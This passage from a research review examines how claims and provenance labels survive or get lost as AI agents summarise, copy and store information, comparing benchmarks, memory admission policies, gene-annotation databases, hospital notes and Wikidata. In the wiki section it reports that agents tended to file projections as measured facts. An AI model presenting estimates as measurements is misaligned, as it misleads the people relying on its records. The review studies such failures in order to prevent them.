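Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five agents, each of which had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted them. In one version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other, each agent received a structured record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return every field. No agent received new evidence. The researchers tested five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using either one model at every stage or all five in a fixed order.

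| At the fifth stage | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed models: kept the claim's meaning | 31% | 96% |
| Mixed models: contradicted the claim | 21% | 2% |
| Mixed models: unsupported additions, as a share of the text | 59% | 3% |
| One model throughout: kept the claim's meaning | 63% | 97% |
| One model throughout: contradicted the claim | 11% | 2% |
| One model throughout: unsupported additions, as a share of the text | 31% | 2% |

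In the mixed chain without the record, most of the loss of meaning happened at the fourth model, Mistral 7B, where the share of claims that kept their meaning fell from 79% to 42%. The models always ran in the same order, so Mistral may have caused the drop, or it may have received text that was already hard to summarise.

The large differences may come from the record's format rather than from agents paying attention to the word "unsupported". An agent can fill the record's claim slot by copying, whereas an agent that has to write a summary usually rewords. The measurements fit this explanation: with the record, the first three models in the mixed chain kept the meaning of every claim, and the average distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, which is hard to achieve without copying almost word for word. A record with the same slots but a meaningless status would show how much the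 format contributes, but Cao and Dou didn't test one and leave tests of the separate components to future work.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) compares formats, but it measures how far a model's answer depends on a source's past reliability. With Qwen3.6-27B, presenting the evidence as a ledger instead of plain text raised this measure by 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Adding a rule for weighing the entries raised it by another 53 points. A structured record may therefore preserve a label without making a model act on it.

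The labels themselves survived less well than the claims. Mistral returned all the fields correctly in only 65% of its outputs, yet the next model, Granite, scored 99.9%. The rate could recover because the framework supplied the expected fields at each stage and checked each agent against those. If *p*ᵢ is the share of complete outputs at stage *i*, the share of chains in which every agent returned everything must satisfy

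1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ unbroken chains ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ.

This gives 64.2% to 64.6% for the mixed chain and 52% to 84% for the chains with one model throughout, where the rate varied between 84% and 94%. A health authority that relied on agents to copy the word "recalled" from one document to the next could lose it in a large share of cases, so software should carry the label and reattach it at each step.

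### Warnings that summaries leave out

Cao and Dou's text-only agents never received a warning, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly a warning disappears from ordinary prose. Studies of cautiously worded claims come closer to showing this, since "possibly" and "according to the council" serve much the same purpose as a label.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword single sentences without changing their meaning. Between 38% and 64% of paraphrased scientific findings expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, as did up to 75% of newspaper-style rewrites. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual gap behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

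Repeated paraphrasing raised the certainty of more sentences in medical text. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each round had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the share after five would have been 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so some sentences seem less likely to change than others. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Another model compared the certainty of the sentences in each pair. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did, but people often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain.

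Summaries can also drop the claim altogether. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries of clinical text kept 55% of the uncertain diagnoses. Of those, 43% were still uncertain and 42% had become definite, so only about 24% of the original uncertain diagnoses were still presented as uncertain. A prompt designed to protect the uncertainty raised that share to about 42%.

Neither study tested a bracketed label such as "48,210 (recalled)", which may be easier to keep than a hedge such as "may" in the middle of a sentence. But an agent shortening a briefing might well cut the label to save words, and the number would then look like an ordinary official figure.

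### How one recalled number becomes two sources

Losing the label has a second effect, because a restated figure can look like confirmation of the original:

1. An agent recalls 48,210 and enters it in the towns table.
2. A second agent reads the table and writes in a briefing that the town "has just over 48,000 residents".
3. A third agent finds the table and the briefing, sees that they agree, and reports that two sources support the figure.
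4. The council copies the figure from the plan into its annual report, which looks like a third source.

Each agent may have done its task properly. The error is in counting documents instead of origins. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for counting origins. An entry with no parents is its own root, and any other entry has all the roots of its parents. A claim copied through five summaries still has one root. But a missing link creates a false root. If the briefing doesn't name the table as its source, the rule gives two roots instead of one.

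*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that a record's lineage can't be recovered exactly when different lineages could have produced the same visible text. The council's report, for example, would contain the same sentence whether the council had counted its residents or copied the plan.

*Data Fusion* (2015), a chapter on reconciling databases, shows that copying between two sources is more likely when more of the values they share are false, since correct sources would agree anyway. Two AI agents, however, may record the same false population figure because they used the same model and recalled the same number, without either having read the other's entry.

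A second entry can also be worth something between nothing and a full source. For estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size and a correlation of ρ between them, *k* estimates are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three copies of one number (ρ = 1) are worth one estimate, and three separate counts (ρ = 0) are worth three. Three partly related estimates with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.5.

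Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite this formula in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* and test the common instruction to count each source only once. They gave models six reports from two sources and compared the models' answers with the exact probability. When reports from the same source contained independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers became less accurate because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate on these reports, but it helped when the reports were exact copies. An agent therefore needs to know how two entries are related before it can decide how much to discount the second.

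### Whether models mistake copies for confirmation

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, presented as reports from invented news outlets. A small Llama 3.2 model accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical ones. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for an increase.

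With ten copies, acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. Kawada and Kellis also found that most of the models they tested discounted exact repetitions much more than their equation for single messages predicts. Models therefore seem somewhat sensitive to copying, but this sensitivity isn't reliable.

Stating where the reports came from helped some models much more than others. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79%. The note made no significant difference to the other two models. A table listing each report's original source, without any instruction, reduced acceptance to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but phi4 still accepted 88%. All four models are old, and newer ones may use such a table better.

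If the copies were removed, models would not need to understand a note. Software that compares wording found 92% of reprints with small edits but none of 600 articles that three models had rewritten. Agents tend to reword what they read, so this is a serious limitation. A second method, which checks whether a report contains new names, recognised most of the rewrites but only 17% of the naturally occurring cases in which journalists had drawn on the same source. It would also have little to compare in an entry about a town's population, which contains few names.

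Deduplication helped when one report wasn't enough for the model to accept a claim. In a simulation with 15,084 real articles into which the researchers had inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from 57–67% to 9%. Deduplication would do little for a model that accepts a claim from a single report, because one copy of the false claim always remains.

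### A memory with a log and a separate reader

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a shared record with the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. Over six rounds, six agents receive documents, see the entries already in the memory, and propose new ones. An admission policy determines which proposals enter the memory, and the software logs every read and write. A separate model, the reader, then answers a question using only the memory.

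The content is fictional, so the researchers know which documents are true and which are copies. In one case, two documents name different people as the new head of a county board, and a register document later confirms one of them. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

When the memory contained one false entry and no true one, the reader repeated the false entry in 97–99% of 553 probes. The design partly explains this rate, since the instructions described the entries as vetted and told the reader to use nothing else. The reader also saw no provenance labels. The result is still relevant to the towns table, where a recalled 48,210 may be the only value in its cell and planners may have no other source open.

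A true entry beside the false one helped considerably. The reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 such probes, and gave both answers in another 29%. Counting both kinds of response, Qwen mentioned the false answer in 60% of cases and Claude in 16%. When three or more false entries appeared with one true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, but there were only 24 such cases. All the cases with exactly one false entry and a true one came from the same kind of scenario, so the benefit may be smaller in others.

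### Deciding which entries to admit

Li and colleagues compared several admission policies. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Policy | False proposals admitted | True proposals admitted | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority of the cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
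| A model decides | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| At least two different sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Authoritative source type | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The last policy admits a claim if a recent document of an authoritative type, such as a register, supports it and nothing contradicts it. It cut false answers to 6–9%, compared with 22–47% for the other policies that the researchers count as still answering. The comparison excludes Claude's judgements of its own team's proposals, which reduced false answers to 19% but also reduced true answers to 40%.

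The source-type policy also refused 52–87% of true proposals. The reader lost fewer true answers than this suggests, partly because agents often proposed the same fact several times. The losses varied by scenario. In two kinds of scenario that supplied an authoritative document, the reader was right in 90% of cases. It was never right in scenarios that paired a background fact with later news, where the policy admitted nothing. In the towns table, a similar rule might work well for cities in the national database but leave the smallest towns blank.

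The policy also depends completely on the declared type being accurate. In 80 of the 400 set-ups, the researchers added a reworded copy of a false document. They declared 40 of these copies to be web text, and the policy rejected every one. They declared the other 40 to be register documents, and the policy admitted the false claim in 35 of those set-ups. The reader repeated the claim in 28 of the 40 (70%).

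Those 28 cases were all of the policy's false answers across the 400 set-ups. The overall rate of 6–9% therefore depends largely on how many set-ups the researchers gave a falsely labelled document, which was one in ten. If a quarter of the set-ups had contained one, and the reader had repeated the claim at the same rate, the overall rate would have been about 18%. A towns table that accepts anything marked "retrieved" would have the same weakness if agents wrote that label themselves.

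### Why removing duplicates does not remove the error

The policy that requires two different sources first merges nearly identical texts. It rejected every word-for-word copy of a false document but accepted most reworded copies as second sources. The reader repeated the false claim in 68% of the set-ups where a reworded copy was declared to be web text. The policy also rejected true claims supported only by a document and an exact copy of it. Whether it accepted a claim depended more on the form of the second document than on whether the claim was true.

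Li and colleagues then tested Mem0, a memory system for agents that merges repeated entries as it stores them. It merged 67% of the entries from Gemma's agents and 86% of those from Llama's. The share of false answers hardly changed for Gemma, at 32%, and fell from 47% to 41% for Llama. Mem0 had mostly merged new false entries into existing false ones. Similarly, merging the table's 48,210 with the briefing's "just over 48,000" would remove the repetition but leave the recalled number in the record.

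When the researchers gave the two-source policy the true copying relationships, it rejected all the copies, reworded or not. But it admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, unrelated document behind them, compared with 90% of true ones. Even perfect knowledge of lineage can't rule out false claims, because two sources with separate origins can both be wrong.

It is less clear how much harm the agents' copying does. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without letting the agents read the shared memory. Claude's agents then made 2.2 proposals per set-up instead of 8.3, so most of their proposals had depended on earlier entries. But the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27, because the false claims came from the documents. The memory accepted every proposal in this test. Copying might do more harm if acceptance depended on how many agents supported a proposal,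 but the researchers didn't test that.

The benchmark also shows why agents can't be the only source of lineage records. The instructions required agents to name any shared entry that a proposal relied on, but Qwen's agents made 78 proposals in the main set-ups and never named one. The system also allowed agents to dispute or replace entries, but none of the policies did so, and all 1,695 false entries stayed in memory until the end.

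### MAP-Graph: checking an entry's ancestors

Other designs use lineage when an agent is about to act. *MAP-Graph*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), records which sources and earlier entries each new entry came from. Suppose one agent summarises a forum post and another summarises that summary. The second summary may look harmless, but MAP-Graph can trace it back to the post and block an action that relies on it.

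The system gives each entry a trust score between 0 and 1, which is the product of six factors:

trust = *S* × *I* × *F* × *P* × *V* × *A*

*S* is the lowest trust rating among the entry's sources, and *I* is a penalty for untrusted, private or withdrawn ancestors. *F* falls as agents restate the entry. *P* is 1 if the agent has permission to read the entry and 0 if not, *V* is a small bonus for trusted ancestors, and *A* is the reliability of the agent that wrote the entry. The entry needs a score of 0.30 for an agent to use it to answer a question, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a risky one.

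Under these rules, a population figure that an agent recalled would normally score about 0.70, which is surprisingly high and enough for an ordinary action. *S* defaults to 0.80 for an entry with no recorded source, and for an entry that an agent wrote, *F* is 0.92 and *A* is normally 0.95. If the statistics office's page were in view, the entry would inherit it as a source even if the agent had ignored it. A health authority would need to change these rules before using the system to separate retrieved figures from recalled ones.

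The researchers tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks involving business documents, software and research. It allowed unsafe actions in 1.5% of them, compared with 20.8% for a system that had the same labels on each entry but didn't trace ancestors. All MAP-Graph's unsafe actions were in the 450 tasks designed to test whether the system considered an action's risk. MAP-Graph made exactly the right decision in 73% of tasks. Its reported success rate of 95% also counts tasks in which it chose the wrong kind of precaution.

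The benefit of tracing ancestors depended heavily on the model. On a subset of 540 tasks, the rate of unsafe actions with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.6% to 2.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 2.6% to 1.3%, and with GLM-4-9B from 1.3% to 0.2%. For GLM, the simpler system completed more tasks successfully. Removing the final check before an action raised MAP-Graph's rate of unsafe actions from 1.5% to 27%, so recording lineage did little to prevent them without that check.

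The benchmark supplied the trust labels, and the researchers ran each test once. The tests covered poisoned, private and withdrawn information, so the results don't show how well MAP-Graph would handle unintentional errors of memory.

### Veracium: withholding claims that only others have made

Veracium, a memory library for personal assistants, uses a stricter rule. If a claim is supported only by text written by a third party, such as an email the user received, the assistant may mention it only as unverified. Information from mixed sources gets the trust level of the weakest one, so a summary can't make a doubtful email look reliable.

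In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) developed the library after comparing ways of storing an invented user's messages. One was a graph that stored each third-party claim with the name of whoever had made it. Spencer planted false claims in the messages and asked 14 questions about them, three times each. The assistant asserted none of the claims when it used the graph. It also asserted none when it used the original messages, presumably because they still included the senders' names. When it used either of two systems that condensed the messages into plain notes, it asserted false claims in response to two of the 14 questions. Keeping a claim attached to its author seems to have mattered more than the storage format.

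Fourteen questions are too few to establish a difference. A system with a true failure rate of 19% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. The questions also followed similar templates, and nobody adapted the false claims to get around the defences.

A separate test used six deceptive emails of varying plausibility. The assistant asserted claims from three of them when it used a plain store and from none when it used the graph. Spencer also reports that an assistant could still assert a claim flagged "unconfirmed". An agent using the towns table might similarly copy 48,210 into a plan and ignore the word "recalled" beside it. A rule that software enforces, such as leaving recalled figures out of the plan until someone confirms them, wouldn't depend on how the agent responds to the word.

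Veracium's own rule has been tested much less than the graph. Spencer ran it on 200 real conversations with planted claims and found no failures, but calls this an internal smoke test, not evidence that the library is ready for production.

Strict rules also suppress true information. While preparing the comparison, Spencer had to remove five of 220 questions because a model with access to all the messages declined to state facts that appeared only in other people's emails, such as one from a relative. Such rules would suppress much more in the towns table, where even the census comes from a third party. The health authority would have to list the outside sources that agents may rely on. It would also need a separate rule for recalled figures, since a number from a model's memory isn't third-party text.

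## Observation of labelled records in long use

Experiments on labels last minutes or days, but biologists, hospital doctors and Wikidata's editors have worked with origin-labelled records for years. Researchers can learn from these records which labels people keep up to date, which they ignore and what happens to old entries. But nobody assigned the labels at random, so if entries with one label are more accurate than entries with another, the cause may be the kinds of entry that tend to get each label.

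| Record | Who assigns the label | Who checks it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene and protein databases | Curators for their own entries, software for the rest | Curators, mostly when evidence or rules change | Researchers who filter by code, and databases deciding what to keep |
| Hospital notes | The records software, for every character | No reported check | Mainly researchers who study notes |
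| Wikidata | The editor who adds the reference | Researchers, in occasional audits | Researchers who score entries |
| Project wikis kept with AI agents | The agent | The people on the project | The same people |

### How gene annotations get their codes

Curators assign the experimental codes as they read papers. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that curators drew new experimental annotations from roughly 15,000 papers in three years. By July 2025 the Gene Ontology had 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, 14% more than in November 2022. Both counts exclude annotations that record only that one protein binds another.

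Software produces far more Gene Ontology annotations than curators do. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, report that over 98% were made without a curator's oversight. In the protein database UniProtKB, curators had reviewed about 0.3% of entries by January 2026, when release notes hosted by DDBJ (2026), Japan's DNA data bank, listed 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones. Even a reviewed entry may rest on indirect evidence. According to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026), only 21.2% of the entries in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProtKB, have evidence from the protein itself that it exists.

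The current share of experimental annotations in the Gene Ontology depends on which annotations a release includes. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 8,883,119 annotations for 5,557 species. The June release notice, *Important* (2026), lists 14,736,040 annotations for 171 species. If the number of experimental annotations had stayed at its July 2025 level, their share would have been 13% in March and 8% in June.

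Curators recheck annotations when new experiments contradict them, when guidelines change or when the consortium retires a term. For example, Aleksander and colleagues describe a manual review of more than 2,000 annotations after the consortium retired some terms for binding to histones, the proteins that package DNA. An entry unaffected by these events can keep its code for years without anyone looking at it.

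The code also depends on whether a curator or software did the last step. In the PAN-GO project, curators work out which functions related genes probably inherited from a common ancestor, and the resulting annotations get their own code, IBA. When software applies the same family trees to further species, the annotations get IEA, the code for unreviewed software output. A researcher who discards everything marked IEA therefore loses some annotations that rest on curators' reasoning.

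According to Aleksander and colleagues, the Gene Ontology does not accept functions predicted by recent AI models because the predictions aren't precise enough. In a test of AI-written definitions for new terms, some were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors. UniProt does use a language model, ProtNLM, to name protein functions, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights*.

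### Which codes proved reliable

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated how many curated annotations were wrong without testing any genes in a laboratory. They paired genes with similar sequences and calculated precision, the share of one gene's annotations that the other gene also had. They then added errors on purpose, at rates from 2% to 40%, and measured how fast precision fell. Extending that line back to the precision of error-free annotations gives the error rate:

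error rate = (error-free precision − observed precision) / fall in precision per unit of added error

For annotations that curators inferred from similar sequences (code ISS), this is (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282, or 49%. For all other curated annotations, it is 13–18%.

The 49% is uncertain because it depends on the error-free precision, which Jones and colleagues had to estimate. If the true value were 0.412 instead of 0.442, the 49% would fall to 38%. The group with the 13–18% rate included authors' statements and curators' inferences, so that figure is not an error rate for experiments.

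Škunca and colleagues instead followed annotations over time. They took a release from 2008 and checked what had happened to its annotations by 2011, using the measure

reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected + removed)

where "confirmed" means that a new experiment supported the annotation. Average reliability was 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for those that curators had made without direct experimental evidence. Many researchers had assumed the opposite, and some had ranked the code for traceable author statements as highly as direct experiments.

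Reliability counts only the annotations that gain experimental support or disappear, so neither number is the chance that an annotation is right. If, out of 100 annotations, 13 gain support, 12 disappear and 75 stay as they were, reliability is 0.52, however many of the 75 are right. A single batch of withdrawals can also sharply lower a code's score. Curators had withdrawn many mouse annotations with the code for reviewed computational analysis because they doubted some of the papers behind them. Without that code, the curators' score rises to 0.58, slightly above the software's.

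The electronic code also covers sources of very different quality. Annotations derived from official enzyme numbers were among the most reliable, and those transferred between species by comparing genomes were the least reliable. A separate field names the source, but Škunca and colleagues write that many users and tools ignore it. The health authority would have the same problem if the label "retrieved" covered both the national statistics office and a website that copies old census tables.

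*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) compared 7,255 entries with laboratory findings on 37 enzyme families. Swiss-Prot had error rates close to 0% for most families. In three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across groups of related families. In one of these databases, 85% of the errors were claims more specific than the evidence allowed, such as naming an enzyme's exact reaction when only its broad group was clear.

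Swiss-Prot's curators probably deserve much of the credit for its accuracy, but Schnoes and colleagues point out that it also has a disproportionate number of well-studied proteins, which are easier to annotate correctly. The enzyme families were also harder than average for software to annotate, because closely related enzymes carry out different reactions. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, a later laboratory study of a single enzyme class, researchers tested 122 proteins and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class might be wrongly annotated. That result doesn't extend to other classes either.

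### How an inference becomes evidence

Software annotates most new genes by finding a similar sequence in the database and copying its recorded function. The new entry can then serve as the match for another gene, and so on. If the first function was wrong, every copy is wrong too, and later entries may be less and less similar to the gene originally studied.

Schnoes and colleagues describe a bacterial protein labelled "mandelate racemase", although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. They found 11 other very similar sequences with the same apparently wrong label. In the archive they examined over time, almost none of the entries submitted in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. Copying wrong labels would produce such a rise, but so would a growing number of difficult sequences. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects because the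 archive didn't record how each entry's function was assigned.

The evidence code ISS shows that a curator relied on a similar sequence, but not necessarily which of that sequence's annotations. Jones and colleagues tried to trace chains of inferred annotations and failed, because an annotation's reference pointed to an outside record that could match several sequences. They showed that inferred annotations were less accurate as a group, but couldn't determine how much of the error came from copying. They advised searching back along the chain for an annotation with a different basis, and not inferring from an annotation that was itself inferred. Some curators already followed the second rule.

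Free text is even harder to trace. In *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) found that UniProtKB entries heavily reused one another's sentences, often without stating where a sentence came from. They had to trace sentences by searching for the same wording in other entries. According to the more recent *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, UniProtKB now indicates the paper, rule or algorithm behind each piece of information.

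Missing lineage also stops corrections from spreading. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* explains that databases can often update linked records automatically, but not records that copied an annotation without recording the source. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong entries they had found, 96% still listed the same function. The archive keeps submissions as their authors wrote them, so its staff can't simply correct them.

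Errors are easier to correct when they are known to share an origin. In *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations*, researchers used machine learning to find suspicious annotations. Scientists from the original project replied that the errors came from a small part of one analysis from 2001–2002 and had since been corrected.

The literature on these errors seems to contain a binding error of its own. Schnoes and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 49% of "computationally annotated sequences" in the Gene Ontology could be wrong. The figure appears to come from Jones and colleagues, whose estimate was for annotations that curators had made.

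### Who filters by code

Škunca and colleagues report that many users give electronic annotations less weight or leave them out. Recent examples are easy to find:

- *ScGOclust*, a tool for comparing cell types between species, has a recommended setting that removes electronic annotations.
- *GOAnnotator*, a system that predicts what proteins do, uses only annotations with experimental codes or certain codes assigned by curators.
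- In *Human xenobiotic metabolism proteins have full-length and split homologs*, researchers repeated an analysis without electronic annotations, then with experimental ones only.

Other papers, such as *Enrichment analysis applied to disease prognosis*, a study of human genes from the 2010s, use all annotations without filtering them. These examples don't show how common filtering is or whether it leads to better conclusions. Filtering can remove true annotations as well as false ones, particularly for species that few laboratories study.

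In 2018 the Gene Ontology added codes for experiments that test thousands of genes at once, so that users could filter out the results if they wanted. *The Gene Ontology Resource* explains that these experiments can produce many false positives. Curators also reviewed papers with more than 40 annotations under a single code, and relabelled or removed annotations.

Some publishers filter labelled records for their users. Bader Lab's *Gene Set Statistics for Release May_01_2026* (2026) lists 23,306 groups of mouse genes when electronic annotations are included and 23,078 when they are left out. The difference is 1%, but a group can stay on the list after losing some of its genes, so the counts may understate how much the filtering removes.

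Since 2025, UniProt has also used evidence codes to help decide which proteins stay in UniProtKB. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep reviewed entries and proteins from selected reference species, but would keep other unreviewed entries only if they had experimental Gene Ontology annotations or other important data, such as a known structure. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 58.8 million entries due for removal out of 200 million in January 2026. The sequences remain in an archive, but ordinary searches no longer find them. A code that a curator chose years ago can therefore keep a protein visible, while unstudied proteins become harder to find and perhaps less likely to be studied.

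### Typed, copied and imported text in hospital notes

Epic's hospital records software logs how each character entered a note. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Michael Wang and colleagues, 2017) used these logs to examine 23,630 daily notes by 460 clinicians at one San Francisco medical centre. Miller's *Copy, paste, repeat* reports that clinicians typed 18% of the text in these notes and copied 46%, and that the software imported the other 36%, which included laboratory results.

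The team's conference abstract, *How Original?*, gives slightly different shares for the same number of notes: 50% copied and 33% imported. It reports typed shares of 11.8% for junior doctors, 16.2% for students and 14.1% for hospital specialists. All three are below the overall 18%, so the abstract probably mixes two kinds of average. By any of these figures, typed text made up less than a fifth of a note.

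*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) covers 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of junior doctors' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Senior doctors' notes were much shorter, and their copied share didn't change.

One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 junior doctors' notes with test results, orders and medication records. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. In one case, a doctor had copied "No new imaging" from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours.

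These numbers don't establish that copying caused the errors. The reviewer didn't check typed or imported text, so there is no error rate to compare with that of copied text. Omissions made up 61% of the errors. For example, one plan didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, but a doctor who types a plan can forget that too. The best evidence that copying caused errors comes from the 58 statements that had gone out of date, which were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text (a correlation of 0.22). However, they were also more common in notes written later in a patient's stay.

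Because the software assigns these labels, they don't depend on a doctor's memory or honesty. But Grattan and colleagues warn that when text passes through several notes, Epic may credit an intermediate author instead of the first one. Almost half of the reviewed notes contained text from another author, so this could often matter. If the towns table worked this way, a population copied from a briefing might be labelled as coming from the briefing, even if the briefing's author had taken it from an agent's memory.

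Miller reports Wang's view that newer systems help doctors see who entered a passage, when and how. Neither Wang's nor Grattan's team measured whether doctors look at this information, or whether they catch more errors when they do. Grattan and colleagues used it for their own review, highlighting the copied text and hiding the rest. They suggest showing doctors how much they copy. They also cite research in which banning copy and paste reduced readmissions, but say bans haven't been a lasting way to curb copying.

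There is less evidence on AI-drafted notes. Grattan and colleagues' data end in 2022, and they offer only expectations about AI scribes, which listen to a conversation and draft the note. They hope that scribes will reduce copying, but write that the tools' safety and effectiveness in intensive care are not yet established. They also worry that AI models will pick up copied errors and spread them further.

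AI drafts also fit poorly into the existing categories. Grattan and colleagues count dictated words as direct text and automatically generated words as templated text, and an AI scribe's draft resembles both. If the software logged these drafts as direct text, doctors would appear to be writing more of their notes themselves even though they were writing less.

### Wikidata references that lead back to Wikipedia

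A search found no current count of how many Wikidata statements have a reference. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) examined existing references. Most gave the address of an outside source. Others recorded only that an editor had imported the value from another Wikimedia project, such as a Wikipedia edition. Of the references with the property "imported from Wikimedia project", 92% had no other kind of source information. A statement can have a second reference, so this figure doesn't measure the share of statements that depend only on Wikimedia.

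Many statements also share a reference. One reference, from the Cebuano-language Wikipedia, appeared in over 700,000 statements. An auditor who counted references would count all of these statements as sourced, though they could all depend on the quality of one import.

An import label can be accurate and still be poor evidence. The Wikipedia article it names may cite the census or no source at all, and the article's number may even have come from Wikidata originally.

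*SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how complete Wikidata entries are, treats import references as a breach of Wikidata's policy and ignores them. It scores an entry on how many valid references it has per statement and how many of these are different, weighted equally. A town with ten statements and ten different references would score 1. If all ten statements shared one reference, the score would be about 0.55, and with ten import references it would be 0. The score only counts references, so it doesn't show whether they support the statements. Editors also get no credit for disclosing that a figure came from Wikipedia. Deleting that reference wouldn't change the score, but readers would lose the information about where the figure came from.

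### Two wikis kept with AI agents

The newest of these records are wikis in which AI agents write up a project's results for people and later agents to read. *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a template for such wikis and several projects that used it. Each log entry names a person and the agent that person used. Before saving a page, the agent must go through a checklist, which requires numbers to come from a program's actual output, not an estimate. Authors amend pages but don't delete them.

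Moreira and Sweet introduced the checklist because agents tended to file projections as measured facts. Their two main cases differ somewhat from that description, but in one of them someone did investigate because of a figure's origin label.

In that project, two researchers were building a program that answers set questions about companies from their websites. One of them tested it on three companies and noticed that an answer's source field began "Prior knowledge of", followed by the company's name. The model had filled in answers from its training because it couldn't read the evidence on the page. The label was accurate, and the researcher treated it as a warning.

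The researcher then went back to two earlier experiments, each recorded as having answered all 20 questions. The wiki still had the individual answers, so the researcher could check them without rerunning the experiments. A search for hedging phrases showed that the program had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Without those replies, the scores were 14 and 12. The researcher corrected the program and repeated both experiments, and each scored 18.

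The inflated scores therefore came from a faulty count, not from recalled values or from projections that an agent had presented as measurements. The researcher found the problem through the "prior knowledge" label, but the program had miscounted the model's honest replies that it couldn't find an answer. The audit may also have missed some recalled answers, because a model can answer from memory without hedging, and Moreira and Sweet don't say whether the search covered those. The old count had made the program stop exploring a website too early, and the corrected version read more pages, so the rise to 18 doesn't mean that the audit had been too strict.

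The other case is a 48-page wiki that Moreira built with one agent in 22 days. An early page contained the claim that a certain design was too rigid to compete with the standard method. In Moreira's own later experiments, a modified version came within a few percentage points of the standard method. Those results, rather than a check of the claim's origin, showed that it was an overconfident conclusion.

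Both cases are evidence that people can use recorded origins to find and correct mistakes. They can't establish that the template made this more likely, because Moreira and Sweet had no comparison group and studied their own template in projects that they or their colleagues ran. Two careful researchers who had saved every answer in a spreadsheet might have found the same error.

Because the template forbids deletion, the original score of 20 out of 20 is still in the wiki, and an agent that finds only that page could repeat it. The sequence archive that Schnoes and colleagues studied has a similar policy, and most of its wrong entries stayed uncorrected. Moreira added a note to the page with the wrong claim about the design, directing readers to the later result. If the health authority keeps 48,210 in its table's history after finding that the population is 51,900, the old entry needs a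 similar note.

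## Legal duties, surveys of compliance and reported failures

Curators and wiki editors label entries because their own projects ask them to. Governments, journals and some newspapers now also require people to disclose their use of AI. These rules cover whole texts instead of single figures, but compliance with them shows how people behave when honest labelling could put them at a disadvantage.

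### The EU duty to mark AI-generated content

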